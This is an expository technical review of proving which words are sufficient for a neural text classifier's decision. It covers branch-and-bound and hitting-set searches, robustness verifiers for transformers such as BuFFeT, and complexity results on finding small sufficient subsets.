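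La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a search for sparse adversarial attacks, which flip the prediction by changing as few words as possible. The search generates a batch of changes to k words, keeps the most damaging one, and tries again with k − 1 words until it runs out of attempts. Running the network once on the altered input shows whether the prediction has flipped, so the search does not need the verifier. The paper's supplement shows explanations that the algorithm could find within a two-hour limit only with these attacks.

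### Searching for words to free

The second algorithm looks for the set of words with the highest total cost that can all vary at once without changing the prediction. The remaining words form an ORE because the total cost of the text is fixed, so maximizing the cost of the words that vary minimizes the cost of the words held constant.

The search is a branch-and-bound procedure. It picks a word, finds the best result with that word free, and then the best result with it held fixed. It abandons a branch when the words still available there could not produce a better set than the best found so far. The search runs as follows on the four-input classifier when every input has a cost of 1.

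1. Free a. The held weights total 5, which is at least 4, so the proof succeeds.
2. Test each other input together with a. Freeing b or c leaves a total of 3, so neither can join a. Freeing d leaves 4, so {a,d} is the best set so far.
3. Now hold a and free b. Either c or d can join b, but not both, because a alone has a weight of only 3. This branch therefore has no set of three.
4. Hold both a and b. Only c and d are left, and they cannot beat a set of two, so the search stops.

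The algorithm frees a and d and returns {b,c} as the explanation. The tests in step 2 rule out branches that cannot succeed early, which matters because the number of branches can double with each additional word.

Both algorithms used one of two verifiers, Marabou or Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. But it needed a lot of memory for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at each position in the text. Neurify handled convolutional networks better, but it takes inputs as a square grid, which is awkward for text.

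Timeouts do more harm when the algorithm must also prove that its explanation is optimal. The deletion algorithm still ends with a sufficient subset after a timeout. In the hitting-set procedure, every proposal before the last one is insufficient, so a timeout on the last query leaves the user with no explanation.

### Small networks and long running times

The experiments used sentences from film reviews (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB) and Twitter messages. La Malfa and colleagues chose 40 texts from each collection, half positive and half negative, and deliberately included hard cases such as double negations and mixed opinions. The networks had three to six layers and between 1,300 and 18,000 parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%.

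Each word's embedding had only five numbers, which the researchers found to be the best compromise between accuracy and what they could prove. The networks read at most 50 words of an SST sentence or tweet and 100 words of an IMDB review, although the longest review had 2,315. The largest network they obtained explanations for was fully connected and read 100 words.

The supplement gives running times for balls of three sizes:

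| Radius ε | Average explanation length | Branch and bound | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 176 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 2,540 | 3,563 |

A tenfold increase in the radius made the branch-and-bound search about 300 times slower. The times varied widely, from almost nothing to about twice the average. The table in the supplement gives no unit of time, but seconds would fit the two-hour limit. For some reviews and some values of ε, the search timed out without finding an explanation. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes around the nearest words for most of their results because these were faster to verify and the number of neighbours was easier to interpret than a radius.

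The researchers report that more accurate networks, and networks that read more words, tended to give explanations that fitted the sentiment better. Explanations from weaker networks sometimes included words such as "film" and "and", which they took as a sign of flaws in the classifier. Their evidence is selected examples rather than a score across all the texts.

One example in the supplement suggests caution in reading much into a single word. The input is "strange funny twisted brilliant and macabre", followed by four padding symbols to fill the network's ten input positions. With ε = 0.05, the supplement lists five smallest explanations, each with six elements. All five contain "strange" and "twisted". In three of them, the only other word is "brilliant", "macabre" or "and", alongside three padding symbols. A user who saw only the explanation with "and" might conclude that the network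 had learned something odd about conjunctions, even though "brilliant" would have worked equally well.

Half of each of those three explanations is padding, which is not part of the review. It appears because the verifier can vary the embeddings of padding as well as words. Nobody reading the review could change the padding, so it would make more sense to keep it fixed and leave it out of the explanation.

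### Testing Anchors against a proof

La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether explanations from Anchors were provably sufficient. Anchors uses a language model to generate variations of the text that keep the words in the explanation. An explanation's precision is the share of these variations that get the same prediction as the original text. To check for provable sufficiency, the researchers let each word outside the explanation vary within the box around its 15 nearest neighbours for fully connected networks, or its 25 nearest for convolutional ones.

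| Network | Texts | Average precision | Provably sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

These percentages come from few cases. If each of the first two rows covers 40 texts, their percentages correspond to five and three explanations. The convolutional networks were also tested with larger boxes, so the table does not show that their explanations were inherently more fragile.

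An explanation with high precision can still fail the proof, because precision is an average and a proof has to cover the worst case. La Malfa and colleagues nevertheless expected high-precision explanations to do fairly well, since the boxes are small compared with the range of texts that the language model can generate. They also note that Anchors was not designed to give a worst-case guarantee.

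Some of the failures may come from points in the box that are not words. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, and 15 neighbours can occupy fewer than half of them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, make this objection to proving robustness in embedding space in general. A more irregular shape could exclude such points, but they note that it would require a lot of computation.

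The table counts an explanation as insufficient if any point in the boxes changes the prediction, so it does not show how many would fail on real words. Two other findings suggest that points between words do not cause all the failures. In the image experiments by Bassan and colleagues, where the free features were pixels and intermediate values make sense, at most 25% of the Anchors explanations were sufficient. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of methods for certifying neural networks, also cites a study in which ordinary fully connected and convolutional text classifiers were very brittle when words were substituted. But that study used relaxations too, so loose bounds may have made the classifiers look more brittle than they were.

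A direct test would replace the words that each failed explanation omitted with their actual neighbours. If any combination changed the label, the explanation would fail on real words. If none did, the failure would come only from points that are not words. Long texts have too many combinations to check in full, but even a partial search could confirm many of the failures.

### Requiring or excluding words

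The user can also require certain words to be in the explanation. This "include" constraint always has a solution, because adding words to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient. La Malfa and colleagues use it to repair explanations from methods such as Anchors. They require all the words Anchors chose and search for the fewest extra words that make the set provably sufficient.

They repaired an explanation in this way for "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", which a convolutional network had correctly labelled positive. A repaired explanation is not always as small as possible, because it has to keep every word from the original explanation, including unneeded ones. In the four-input classifier, {c,d} is not sufficient, and its smallest repairs are {a,c,d} and {b,c,d}. Both have three members, although {a,c} and {b,c} are sufficient without d.

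The researchers also used the ORE to investigate why a fully connected network had mislabelled the same sentence as negative. They concluded that the network had failed to recognise that "not" reverses "dreadful" and had treated "not" as evidence for a negative label. The proof shows that the words in the explanation are enough for the negative label, but not why. The researchers' account is plausible, but confirming it would take further tests, for example on sentences that combine "not" with other negative adjectives.

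An exclude constraint bans certain words from the explanation. La Malfa and colleagues use it to detect bias. They call a decision biased if it depends on protected words, such as a director's name in a film review, that is, if changing only those words within their balls or boxes can change the label. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient subset contains a protected word.

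If some sufficient subset contains no protected word, holding all the unprotected words fixed is also sufficient, so changing the protected words cannot affect the label. Conversely, if changing the protected words cannot affect the label, the unprotected words are a sufficient subset. One verifier query can therefore detect bias, by holding every unprotected word fixed and letting the protected ones vary. The full search also gives one smallest explanation, which shows other words that, together with the protected ones, guarantee the label.

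To run that search, La Malfa and colleagues give each protected word a greater weight than all the other words combined. If the explanation with the lowest total weight still contains a protected word, every explanation must contain at least one. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", the search returned seven of the ten words, including "Derrida". The results were similar for a review of an Austin Powers film and for one that mentions the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor. In both cases, the network's input was only ten words long, so a name made up a large part of it.

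Whether this amounts to bias in the ordinary sense depends on the replacement set. For the review that mentions Hayek and Taymor, each box covered the 375 nearest words. The embeddings came from training on sentiment, so some of those neighbours may be words of praise or criticism. If "Hayek" could be replaced by "tedious", the label might reasonably change even if the classifier were not biased about actors. A stricter test would allow only other people's names as replacements. Similarly, a negative result shows only that the label does not depend on the protected words for the replacements in the box.

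### Later work on text

*VeriX*, which appeared as a preprint in 2022, applied the idea to images. It also uses the term "optimal robust explanations", but there "optimal" means subset-minimal rather than minimal under a cost function. For text, the 2021 study still appears to be the only one that computes provably sufficient sets of words for a neural classifier. Later methods either drop the proof or prove something about features other than words.

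Logic Explained Networks produce explanations that look like proofs because they are written as logical formulas. *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) used them to predict tags such as "C#" or "Python" for programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. The input is a list of TF-IDF weights, one for each vocabulary word, and does not include word order. A word's weight is higher when the word is frequent in the question but rare in the collection.

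Training pushes the network to rely on few inputs, and the words with the highest importance scores become candidates for the formula. The method of Jain and colleagues then flips each candidate, removing the word if it is present and adding it if it is absent. It keeps the candidate only if this lowers the predicted probability of the tag. In one example, the network tagged a question about ".NET collections" as C#, although the question never mentioned C#. The older version of the method gave the explanation "not C# and .NET". The new version kept ".NET" but discarded "not C#", because adding "C#" would have made the tag more likely.

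This test shows that ".NET" contributes to the prediction when the rest of the question stays the same. ".NET" would be sufficient only if every question containing it got the C# tag. The method does not check this, and it never varies two words together. The formula also leaves out some of what the network uses, because it records only whether a word counts as present or absent, while the network receives the word's exact weight.

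The method also builds a general formula for each tag by joining common explanations with "or". It tries every combination of a small number of them and picks the most accurate one on a set of validation questions, but this formula may still be wrong for other questions. An exact formula would be possible if only a few yes/no inputs remained. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), which introduced the approach, describes a version that prunes inputs during training. With ten yes/no inputs left, a computer could check all 1,024 combinations of their values. That check would not show whether a formula is exact for the text version, because its TF-IDF weights are not yes/no values.

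The formulas can still help identify influential words, though this is different from proving that those words are enough. Jain and colleagues used the formulas and LIME to explain a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They changed the inputs in order of claimed importance and measured how quickly the prediction weakened, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The formulas scored 0.05, and two versions of LIME scored 0.39 and 0.44. In a survey of 26 people, 22 used the formulas to identify a misleading word that a classifier had learned to rely on, while 16 did so with LIME.

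Jain and colleagues did not test models that read words in sequence, and left extending their method to transformers for future work. Other researchers have produced explanations for transformers, but without proof that they are sufficient. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a transformer to select its own sufficient words and tests the selection by masking the other words.

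Bassan and colleagues produced verified explanations on a language benchmark in an appendix to their 2025 paper on images. They used safeNLP, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes as the first benchmark of its kind. Their method took 0.66 seconds per explanation, against 0.71 seconds for the standard procedure, and both gave explanations with an average of 6.67 features. However, the small network they explained receives a whole sentence as 30 numbers, and those numbers are its features. Each number can depend on the entire sentence, so an explanation that holds seven of them fixed does not tell a reader which words mattered.

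Bassan and colleagues write that changing these numbers slightly preserves the sentence's meaning. Experiments by Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the benchmark, cast doubt on this, because the smallest cubes they tested around a sentence contained almost none of its reworded versions. The proof also doesn't cover the step in which Sentence-BERT, a transformer, turns the sentence into numbers.

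## Can sufficiency be proved for a transformer?

To explain a transformer's decision in terms of words, a proof has to cover the transformer itself, which the safeNLP proofs do not. The two ways to do this are enumeration and relaxation. Enumeration runs the model on every allowed text, which works for any transformer but only with small replacement sets. Relaxation encloses the allowed texts in a region and bounds the model's possible outputs over that region. It covers far more texts at once, but its bounds loosen quickly inside a transformer, and the most recent tests on text classifiers changed only one word at a time. Nobody appears to have used relaxation to compute a sufficient subset of words for a transformer.

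### Checking every text

Enumeration does not require access to the model's weights. A program holds the chosen words in place, fills the other positions with every allowed combination and runs the model on each text. If the label never changes, the chosen words are sufficient. The only condition is that the model always gives the same text the same label. Every counterexample is an actual text that the model labeled differently, so enumeration never wrongly reports that the chosen words are insufficient.

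If each of n free words has k options, including the original word, there are kⁿ texts. The times below assume a model that labels 1,000 short texts per second.

| Free words | Options per word | Texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2,187 | 2 seconds |
| 20 | 2 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6,500 years |
| 15 | 30,522 (BERT's vocabulary) | about 10⁶⁷ | about 10⁵⁷ years |

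If each free word can only stay as it is or become a mask token, a program could prove today that five words of a 25-word sentence are sufficient under masking. The deletion algorithm adds little computation. When it frees another word, it has already checked all the texts in which that word keeps its original value, and a failed test stops at the first counterexample.

Trying every word in a vocabulary is feasible at one position. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* to find the nearest word that changed a classifier's label. They considered it hardly possible for two or more positions. With BERT's vocabulary, two positions allow 930 million texts, which would take about 11 days to check at the same speed.

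### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers combine information from different tokens through attention. From each token's vector, the model computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

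In an ordinary ReLU network, the layers multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights. If x lies between 1 and 3, then 5x lies between 5 and 15, and the multiplication adds no error. Only the ReLU needs an approximation. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the model multiplies two uncertain numbers, and it does so again when it multiplies the attention weights by the values. Attention also spreads uncertainty across the text, because changing one word can affect the vectors at every position after a single layer.

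*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the difficulty comes from multiplying queries by keys, not from softmax. If the values are fixed and each score has a known range, a program can find the largest possible output by sorting the tokens by value and trying each cut-off. For each one, it sets the scores of tokens above the cut-off to their maximum and the rest to their minimum. When the query and a key both vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is intractable in general, even with two tokens.

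### Planes above and below a product

Verifiers handle the products with linear bounds. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Then x − a, y − c and d − y are never negative, and neither are their products:

(x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ cx + ay − ac

(x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ dx + ay − ad

The right-hand sides are planes, one below the surface xy and one above it. Shi and colleagues use this pair. If x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, the lower bound is 2x + y − 2 and the upper bound is 4x + y − 4. At the centre, where x is 2 and y is 3, the product is 6 and the bounds are 5 and 7.

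Planes give tighter bounds than plain ranges when the network next subtracts 2x from the product. Ranges put xy between 2 and 12 and 2x between 2 and 6, but they don't record that both terms contain the same x, so the difference could be anything from −4 to 10. With planes, the lower bound on the difference is y − 2, which is at least 0, and the upper bound is 2x + y − 4, which is at most 6. The true range is exactly 0 to 6.

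At the centre of the rectangle, each plane still misses the product by a quarter of the rectangle's area. This slack quadruples when both widths double. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, each attention score is the sum of 64 products, divided by 8. If every entry of the query and key has a range of width 0.2, the slack in the score at the centre is 0.08. It rises to 0.32 for widths of 0.4 and 1.28 for widths of 0.8. Softmax then raises e to the power of the score, so an error of 1.28 multiplies that score's term by 3.6. Loose bounds in one layer also widen the ranges in the next, so the slack compounds.

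Ataei identifies another source of slack in these verifiers, which bound each operation separately. For example, if p² + q² is at most 1, each square can reach 1 on its own, so separate bounds allow a total of 2. The error is larger with hundreds of numbers, as in layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position by its variance. In GPT-2 small, separate bounds make the second-order term of the variance 767 times too large.

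Shi and colleagues removed the variance from their models' layer normalisation, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same. Their proofs therefore apply to slightly modified transformers.

### From intervals to BuFFeT

The first proofs of robustness to word changes used only ranges. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues recount, Jia and colleagues (2019) drew a box around the embeddings of each word's synonyms and passed the ranges through the network. Huang and colleagues (2019) did the same for typing errors that replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. Both groups worked with convolutional networks or with LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Huang and colleagues computed the box only after the layer that merges the positions, to avoid a box that contains every possible text. This required running the network once for each possible single change, which can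 take tens of thousands of runs.

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers. They trained sentiment classifiers with up to three layers on SST and Yelp reviews, then computed the certified radius, which is the largest distance they could prove one word's embedding can move without changing the label. The table gives averages over ten sentences from each dataset.

| Texts | Layers | Radius with ranges | Radius with planes | Distance to nearest word that changes the label |
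|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrank the radius by a factor of 300 to 1,400 when it was computed with ranges, and by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2 when it was computed with planes. The distance to the nearest word that changes the label hardly moved, which suggests that the bounds became looser while the models stayed about as robust. Loose bounds may not explain all of the remaining gap between the radius and that distance, however, since points in the ball that are not words may also change the label.

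Bonaert and colleagues (2021) later used zonotopes to verify transformers against synonym substitution. Zonotopes are regions that record when two quantities depend on the same source of uncertainty. For example, if t lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a zonotope stores it as 1 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1, and stores 2 − t as 1 − 0.1e. Their sum is then exactly 2, whereas plain ranges would allow anything from 1.8 to 2.2. Liao and colleagues (2023) found exact answers for transformers that use sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, but their method handles only smaller models.

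Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, tightened the bounds on softmax. On three small attention networks for MNIST digits, this let them verify significantly more of the 500 test images.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) introduces BuFFeT, the newest verifier for whole text classifiers. BuFFeT extends the method of Shi and colleagues with a second pair of planes, which touch the surface xy along the other edges of the rectangle. For the upper bound, the second plane is cx + by − bc.

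The product of t and 2 − t, with t again between 0.9 and 1.1, shows why this helps. Its true maximum is 1. The upper plane of Shi and colleagues is 0.81 + 0.2t and the second plane is 1.21 − 0.2t, and both reach 1.03. The average of the two planes is 1.01 for every t.

Taking the smaller of the two planes at each point would give a still tighter bound, but the result would not be a plane, and the number of cases would grow exponentially with the number of operations. Liu and colleagues rewrite the smaller of the two planes, p and q, as p − ReLU(p − q), which lets them use known relaxations of ReLU. In effect, they replace the two planes with the single plane (1 − α)p + αq. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, because a weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound. The method of Shi and colleagues corresponds to α = 0.

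A fast version of BuFFeT uses a simple rule to choose 0 or 1 for each product. A slower version adjusts all the values of α by gradient descent, the technique used to train networks, and stops as soon as the proof succeeds.

Liu and colleagues tested both on ten encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and can classify it. Eight had one, two, three or six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer relative of BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each model, varying one word in each task. With a single layer, the new bounds hardly helped. With six layers, the certified radius in the best cases was 1.8 times the baseline's for the fast version and 3.6 times for the slow one. For TinyBERT, the best case was about 2.7 times the baseline's. The slow version did worse than the baseline in only one of the 1,400 tasks.

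The gain takes a lot of computing. The following are average times in seconds to find the largest certified radius on SST, using two graphics processors:

| Model | Baseline | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

Liu and colleagues also combined their bounds with those of Wei and colleagues on a three-layer model at a fixed radius. The softmax bounds increased the proven lead of the predicted class by 1.2%, BuFFeT by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%. The methods complement each other, but the gains in this test were small.

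### One word or twenty

A short explanation requires a different kind of proof from the ones in these tests. If five words of a 25-word sentence are sufficient, the label must stay the same however the other 20 change together. As with pixels, separate proofs for each of the 20 words would not establish this.

One-word results are still useful for explanations, because any word whose replacement alone can change the label belongs to every sufficient subset. Shi and colleagues also used certified radii to rank words by importance, treating a small radius as a sign that the model is sensitive to the word. In 100 SST sentences, the words ranked most important had an average human sentiment rating of 0.57, and the words ranked least important averaged 0.01, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (very positive or very negative). A ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change affects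 the output, gave 0.47 and 0.40. The deletion algorithm could therefore try to free the words with the largest radii first.

When Shi and colleagues let two words vary instead of one, the certified radius roughly halved. For the three-layer models, it fell from 0.173 to 0.083 on SST and from 0.072 to 0.035 on Yelp. The comparison is rough because the two-word tests used shorter sentences, but the drop fits how linear bounds work, because they add up the possible effects of all the words that vary. If the trend continued, 20 free words would leave about a twentieth of the one-word radius, or 0.009 on SST. The nearest word that changed the label was on average 0.59 away, so a ball of radius 0.009 would probably contain no other words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even the balls in their one-word tests may contain few meaningful words. They suggest using BuFFeT with boxes drawn around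 real alternatives, like those of Casadio and colleagues, but did not test this.

The method's speed also depends on having few free words. Shi and colleagues express the bounds inside attention as functions of the free words only, which cut the time on a small model from about 140–180 seconds to about 25 with almost no loss of precision. They justify this by noting that adversarial attacks usually change few words. An explanation leaves most words free, so much of the speedup would disappear.

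The proofs by Bouri and colleagues cover synonym substitutions at every position at once, but only for LSTMs and convolutional networks that they had trained to respond smoothly to changes in the input. Training a transformer in a similar way might allow proofs in which many words vary, but many of the explanations would then be empty.

### A rough cost for 25 words

BuFFeT's running times allow an order-of-magnitude estimate for explaining one 25-word sentence with the six-layer SST model. It rests on these assumptions:

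- The deletion algorithm makes one query per word, so 25 in total.
- Each search for the largest radius consisted of 10 to 20 queries, so a single query takes between a twentieth and a tenth of the time reported above.
- The cost of a query either stays the same as more words become free or grows in proportion to their number, up to 20.

| Method | If extra free words cost nothing | If cost is proportional to free words |
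|---|---|---|
| Baseline planes | 15–30 seconds | 5–10 minutes |
| BuFFeT, slow version | 20–40 minutes | 7–14 hours |

The right-hand column is somewhat too high, because early queries have few free words. But failed queries with the slow version take longer than successful ones, because the optimiser runs until it reaches its limit.

Even the highest of these figures would be acceptable for an important decision. The more serious problem is that most of the proofs would probably fail. With boxes large enough to contain real synonyms, the bounds may become too loose after the algorithm frees a few words. The algorithm would then keep all the others, and the user would wait hours for an explanation that is correct but contains most of the sentence. Enumeration with masks would take under two hours for the same sentence if 20 words are free, and its explanation would be subset-minimal.

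A program could also combine the two approaches by enumerating the options for a few influential words and using boxes for the rest. If each word has nine options, enumerating two words turns one query into 81, but each query has two fewer uncertain words to bound.

### Words the verifier could not settle

If many proofs fail, the reader needs to know which words are in the explanation only because a proof failed. FaVeX does this for images by sorting pixels into invariant, counterfactual and unknown ones, and the same split would work for text. For example, suppose a model labels the review "a dull and overlong sequel" negative, and the verifier proves that "a" and "and" can vary freely. Those two words are invariant. Replacing "dull" with "charming" changes the label, so "dull" is counterfactual. The verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample for "overlong" and "sequel", so they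 are unknown. The proof establishes that "dull", "overlong" and "sequel" are sufficient together. The split also shows that only "dull" has direct evidence that it matters, while the other two may be included only because the bounds were loose.

Verifiers like BuFFeT would supply only part of this, because they never return a counterexample. Finding counterfactual words would require a separate search through actual texts, since a counterexample that lies between word embeddings would not correspond to a sentence the reader could look at.

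A model may split the word "overlong" into the tokens "over" and "long", and a verifier could find one token invariant and the other unknown. Readers think in words, so it makes sense to free or hold all the tokens of a word together.

### Decoders and larger models

All the text classifiers above are small encoders. Shi and colleagues left out BERT in 2020 because it was too hard to verify tightly, and BuFFeT's largest models are still smaller than BERT. Current chatbots are far larger, and they are decoders, which write text one token at a time.

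Ataei's method works on a decoder, GPT-2 small, but it verifies one attention head at a time. It solves a single optimisation problem that links where the head attends with what it reads there, rather than bounding each operation separately. Ataei applied it to all 144 heads, letting each token's vector move by a small fraction of its length, and compared the bounds with the worst case a direct search found. With five tokens and movements of 1%, the new bound overshot this worst case by about 10% of the range over which the output could actually vary. CROWN, a standard method that passes linear bounds through a network, overshot by more than twice that range, and plain intervals overshot by 19 times that range.

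Computing the new bounds took a median of 22 seconds per head for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN took at most a few hundredths of a second. The method was most accurate for movements of less than about 0.4%, which is probably much less than the effect of replacing a word.

Ataei gives an exact method for one attention head when each free word can be replaced only by words from a list. Suppose the word that supplies the head's query is fixed. If token j has score s_j and value h_j, measured in the direction of interest, the output is the sum of e^(s_j) × h_j divided by the sum of e^(s_j). This exceeds a number λ exactly when the sum of e^(s_j) × (h_j − λ) is positive. Each term depends on only one word, so a program can pick the worst option for each word separately, then adjust λ until the largest possible sum is zero. Repeating this for every option of the query word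 gives the exact worst case. With 15 free words and nine options each, the program computes about 1,100 scores to cover 2 × 10¹⁴ possible texts.

The shortcut applies directly only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at each position depends on other words, so the positions no longer vary independently. Ataei lists proofs through several layers as future work.

A different kind of verifier can handle larger language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies some condition, such as containing no private data. The program searches possible responses, starting with the most probable, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that meet the condition and those that violate it. The bounds are sound however early the search stops, and the researchers computed them for models with 4 to 70 billion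 parameters.

However, BEAVER keeps the prompt fixed, and sufficiency is about what happens when parts of the prompt change. To prove sufficiency with BEAVER, one would have to run it on every allowed prompt. If the model answers with a one-token label, one run of the model per prompt is enough, and the method reduces to enumerating the prompts.

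## How hard is it to find a small sufficient subset?

The estimates so far mostly cover the computation needed to check whether a given set of words is sufficient. Finding a small sufficient set also requires searching among the subsets of the text, and a text of n tokens has 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens.

The deletion algorithm avoids most of this search, because it finds a subset-minimal answer for 100 tokens in 100 checks. At one second per check, that takes less than two minutes. Proving that a subset is the smallest takes more work, because it requires ruling out every subset with one token fewer. If the smallest sufficient subset has five tokens, ruling out the 3.9 million subsets of four would take 45 days. If it has ten, ruling out the 1.9 trillion subsets of nine would take about 60,000 years. The hitting-set procedure can skip many of these subsets, but the number left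 to check can still grow exponentially.

A subset-minimal answer can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a classifier marks a 100-token message as an emergency if the first token is "urgent" or if the other 99 tokens match a standard warning exactly. For a message that meets both conditions, the first token is sufficient alone. But if the deletion algorithm starts by freeing that token, it has to keep the other 99.

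### Complexity classes

Complexity theory groups problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input in the worst case. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is in the class NP if a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take very long. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

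Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network has a sufficient subset of at most k features. The answer depends on what the omitted features may do:

| Omitted features | Checking one subset | Deciding whether a subset of size k exists |
|---|---|---|
| take one fixed value, such as a mask | run the network once | NP-complete |
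| take any allowed value | rule out every counterexample | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| vary at random, and the label must usually stay the same | measure the share of values that keep the label | NP^PP-hard |

If the replacement is a fixed value, also called a baseline, only the search is hard. In the second row, checking a subset is also hard. One counterexample shows that a subset is insufficient, but there is generally no short proof that no counterexample exists. The full problem is to decide whether some subset keeps the label the same under every replacement. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-P") and resemble asking whether a player has a move that works against every reply. Even with an instant verifier, one would still have to search for the subset.

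The third row replaces "for every replacement" with "for a large enough share of replacements". PP is a class of problems about deciding whether more than half of all possibilities have some property, which can be harder than finding one that does. NP^PP covers searches in which a program can get instant answers to such problems.

Barceló and colleagues proved the worst-case result in 2020 for networks with yes/no inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended it to continuous inputs by adding units that detect any value other than 0 or 1 and then force the original prediction. Since those values never produce a counterexample, the problem is as hard as it was with yes/no inputs. Letting embeddings vary continuously does not, in general, make it easier.

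### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The proof for fixed baselines shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. An example is:

(a or c) and (not a or not b) and (b or not c)

Suppose a text has three tokens, a, b and c, where a visible token counts as true and a masked one as false. A network answers "yes" if the formula is true or if all three tokens are visible. ReLU units can compute this, because "not x" is 1 − x and "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1).

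The formula is false when all three tokens are visible, so the network answers "yes" to the full text only because nothing is masked. Once any token is masked, the answer stays "yes" only if the remaining tokens make the formula true. Token a alone makes it true, and so do b and c together. In general, a sufficient subset smaller than the whole text exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding smallest subsets would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

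Finding a nearly smallest subset is still hard. Suppose the formula has 100 variables, and we add 9,900 tokens that it ignores. The network now outputs "yes" if the formula is true or if all 10,000 tokens are visible. If the formula can be true, some set of at most 100 tokens is sufficient, but otherwise only the full text is sufficient. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 99 of the smallest size could distinguish these cases and so solve the puzzle.

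Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that under worst-case sufficiency, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee finding a sufficient subset whose size is within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of features and ε is any number above 0.

### Texts of any length

Because a transformer can read texts of different lengths, we can ask whether some words guarantee a label in every text that contains them. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a basic version of this problem, whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. The paper connects this to abductive explanations with the example of a spam filter, where a set of suspicious keywords is sufficient for the label "spam" if the filter accepts no text that contains all of them.

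If texts can be of unlimited length, no program can correctly tell for every encoder whether it accepts at least one text, so the problem is undecidable. The proof uses puzzles about whether tiles can fill a staircase of some size under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No program can solve all such puzzles. For each puzzle, there is a four-layer encoder that reads a text as a list of tiles and accepts only valid tilings. A program that could tell whether this encoder accepts anything would solve the puzzle.

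These encoders use hard attention, in which each position attends only to the tokens with the highest score. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved the same for ordinary softmax attention, with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count tokens and compare polynomials in the counts. For example, it could accept only texts in which the numbers of a's, b's and c's satisfy a² + b² = c². Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text therefore means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can do for all equations.

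Both proofs rely on numbers whose precision can grow with the length of the text. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable. An encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any extremely long accepted text contains a stretch that can be cut out, and the text will still be accepted. So a program only has to search texts up to a certain length.

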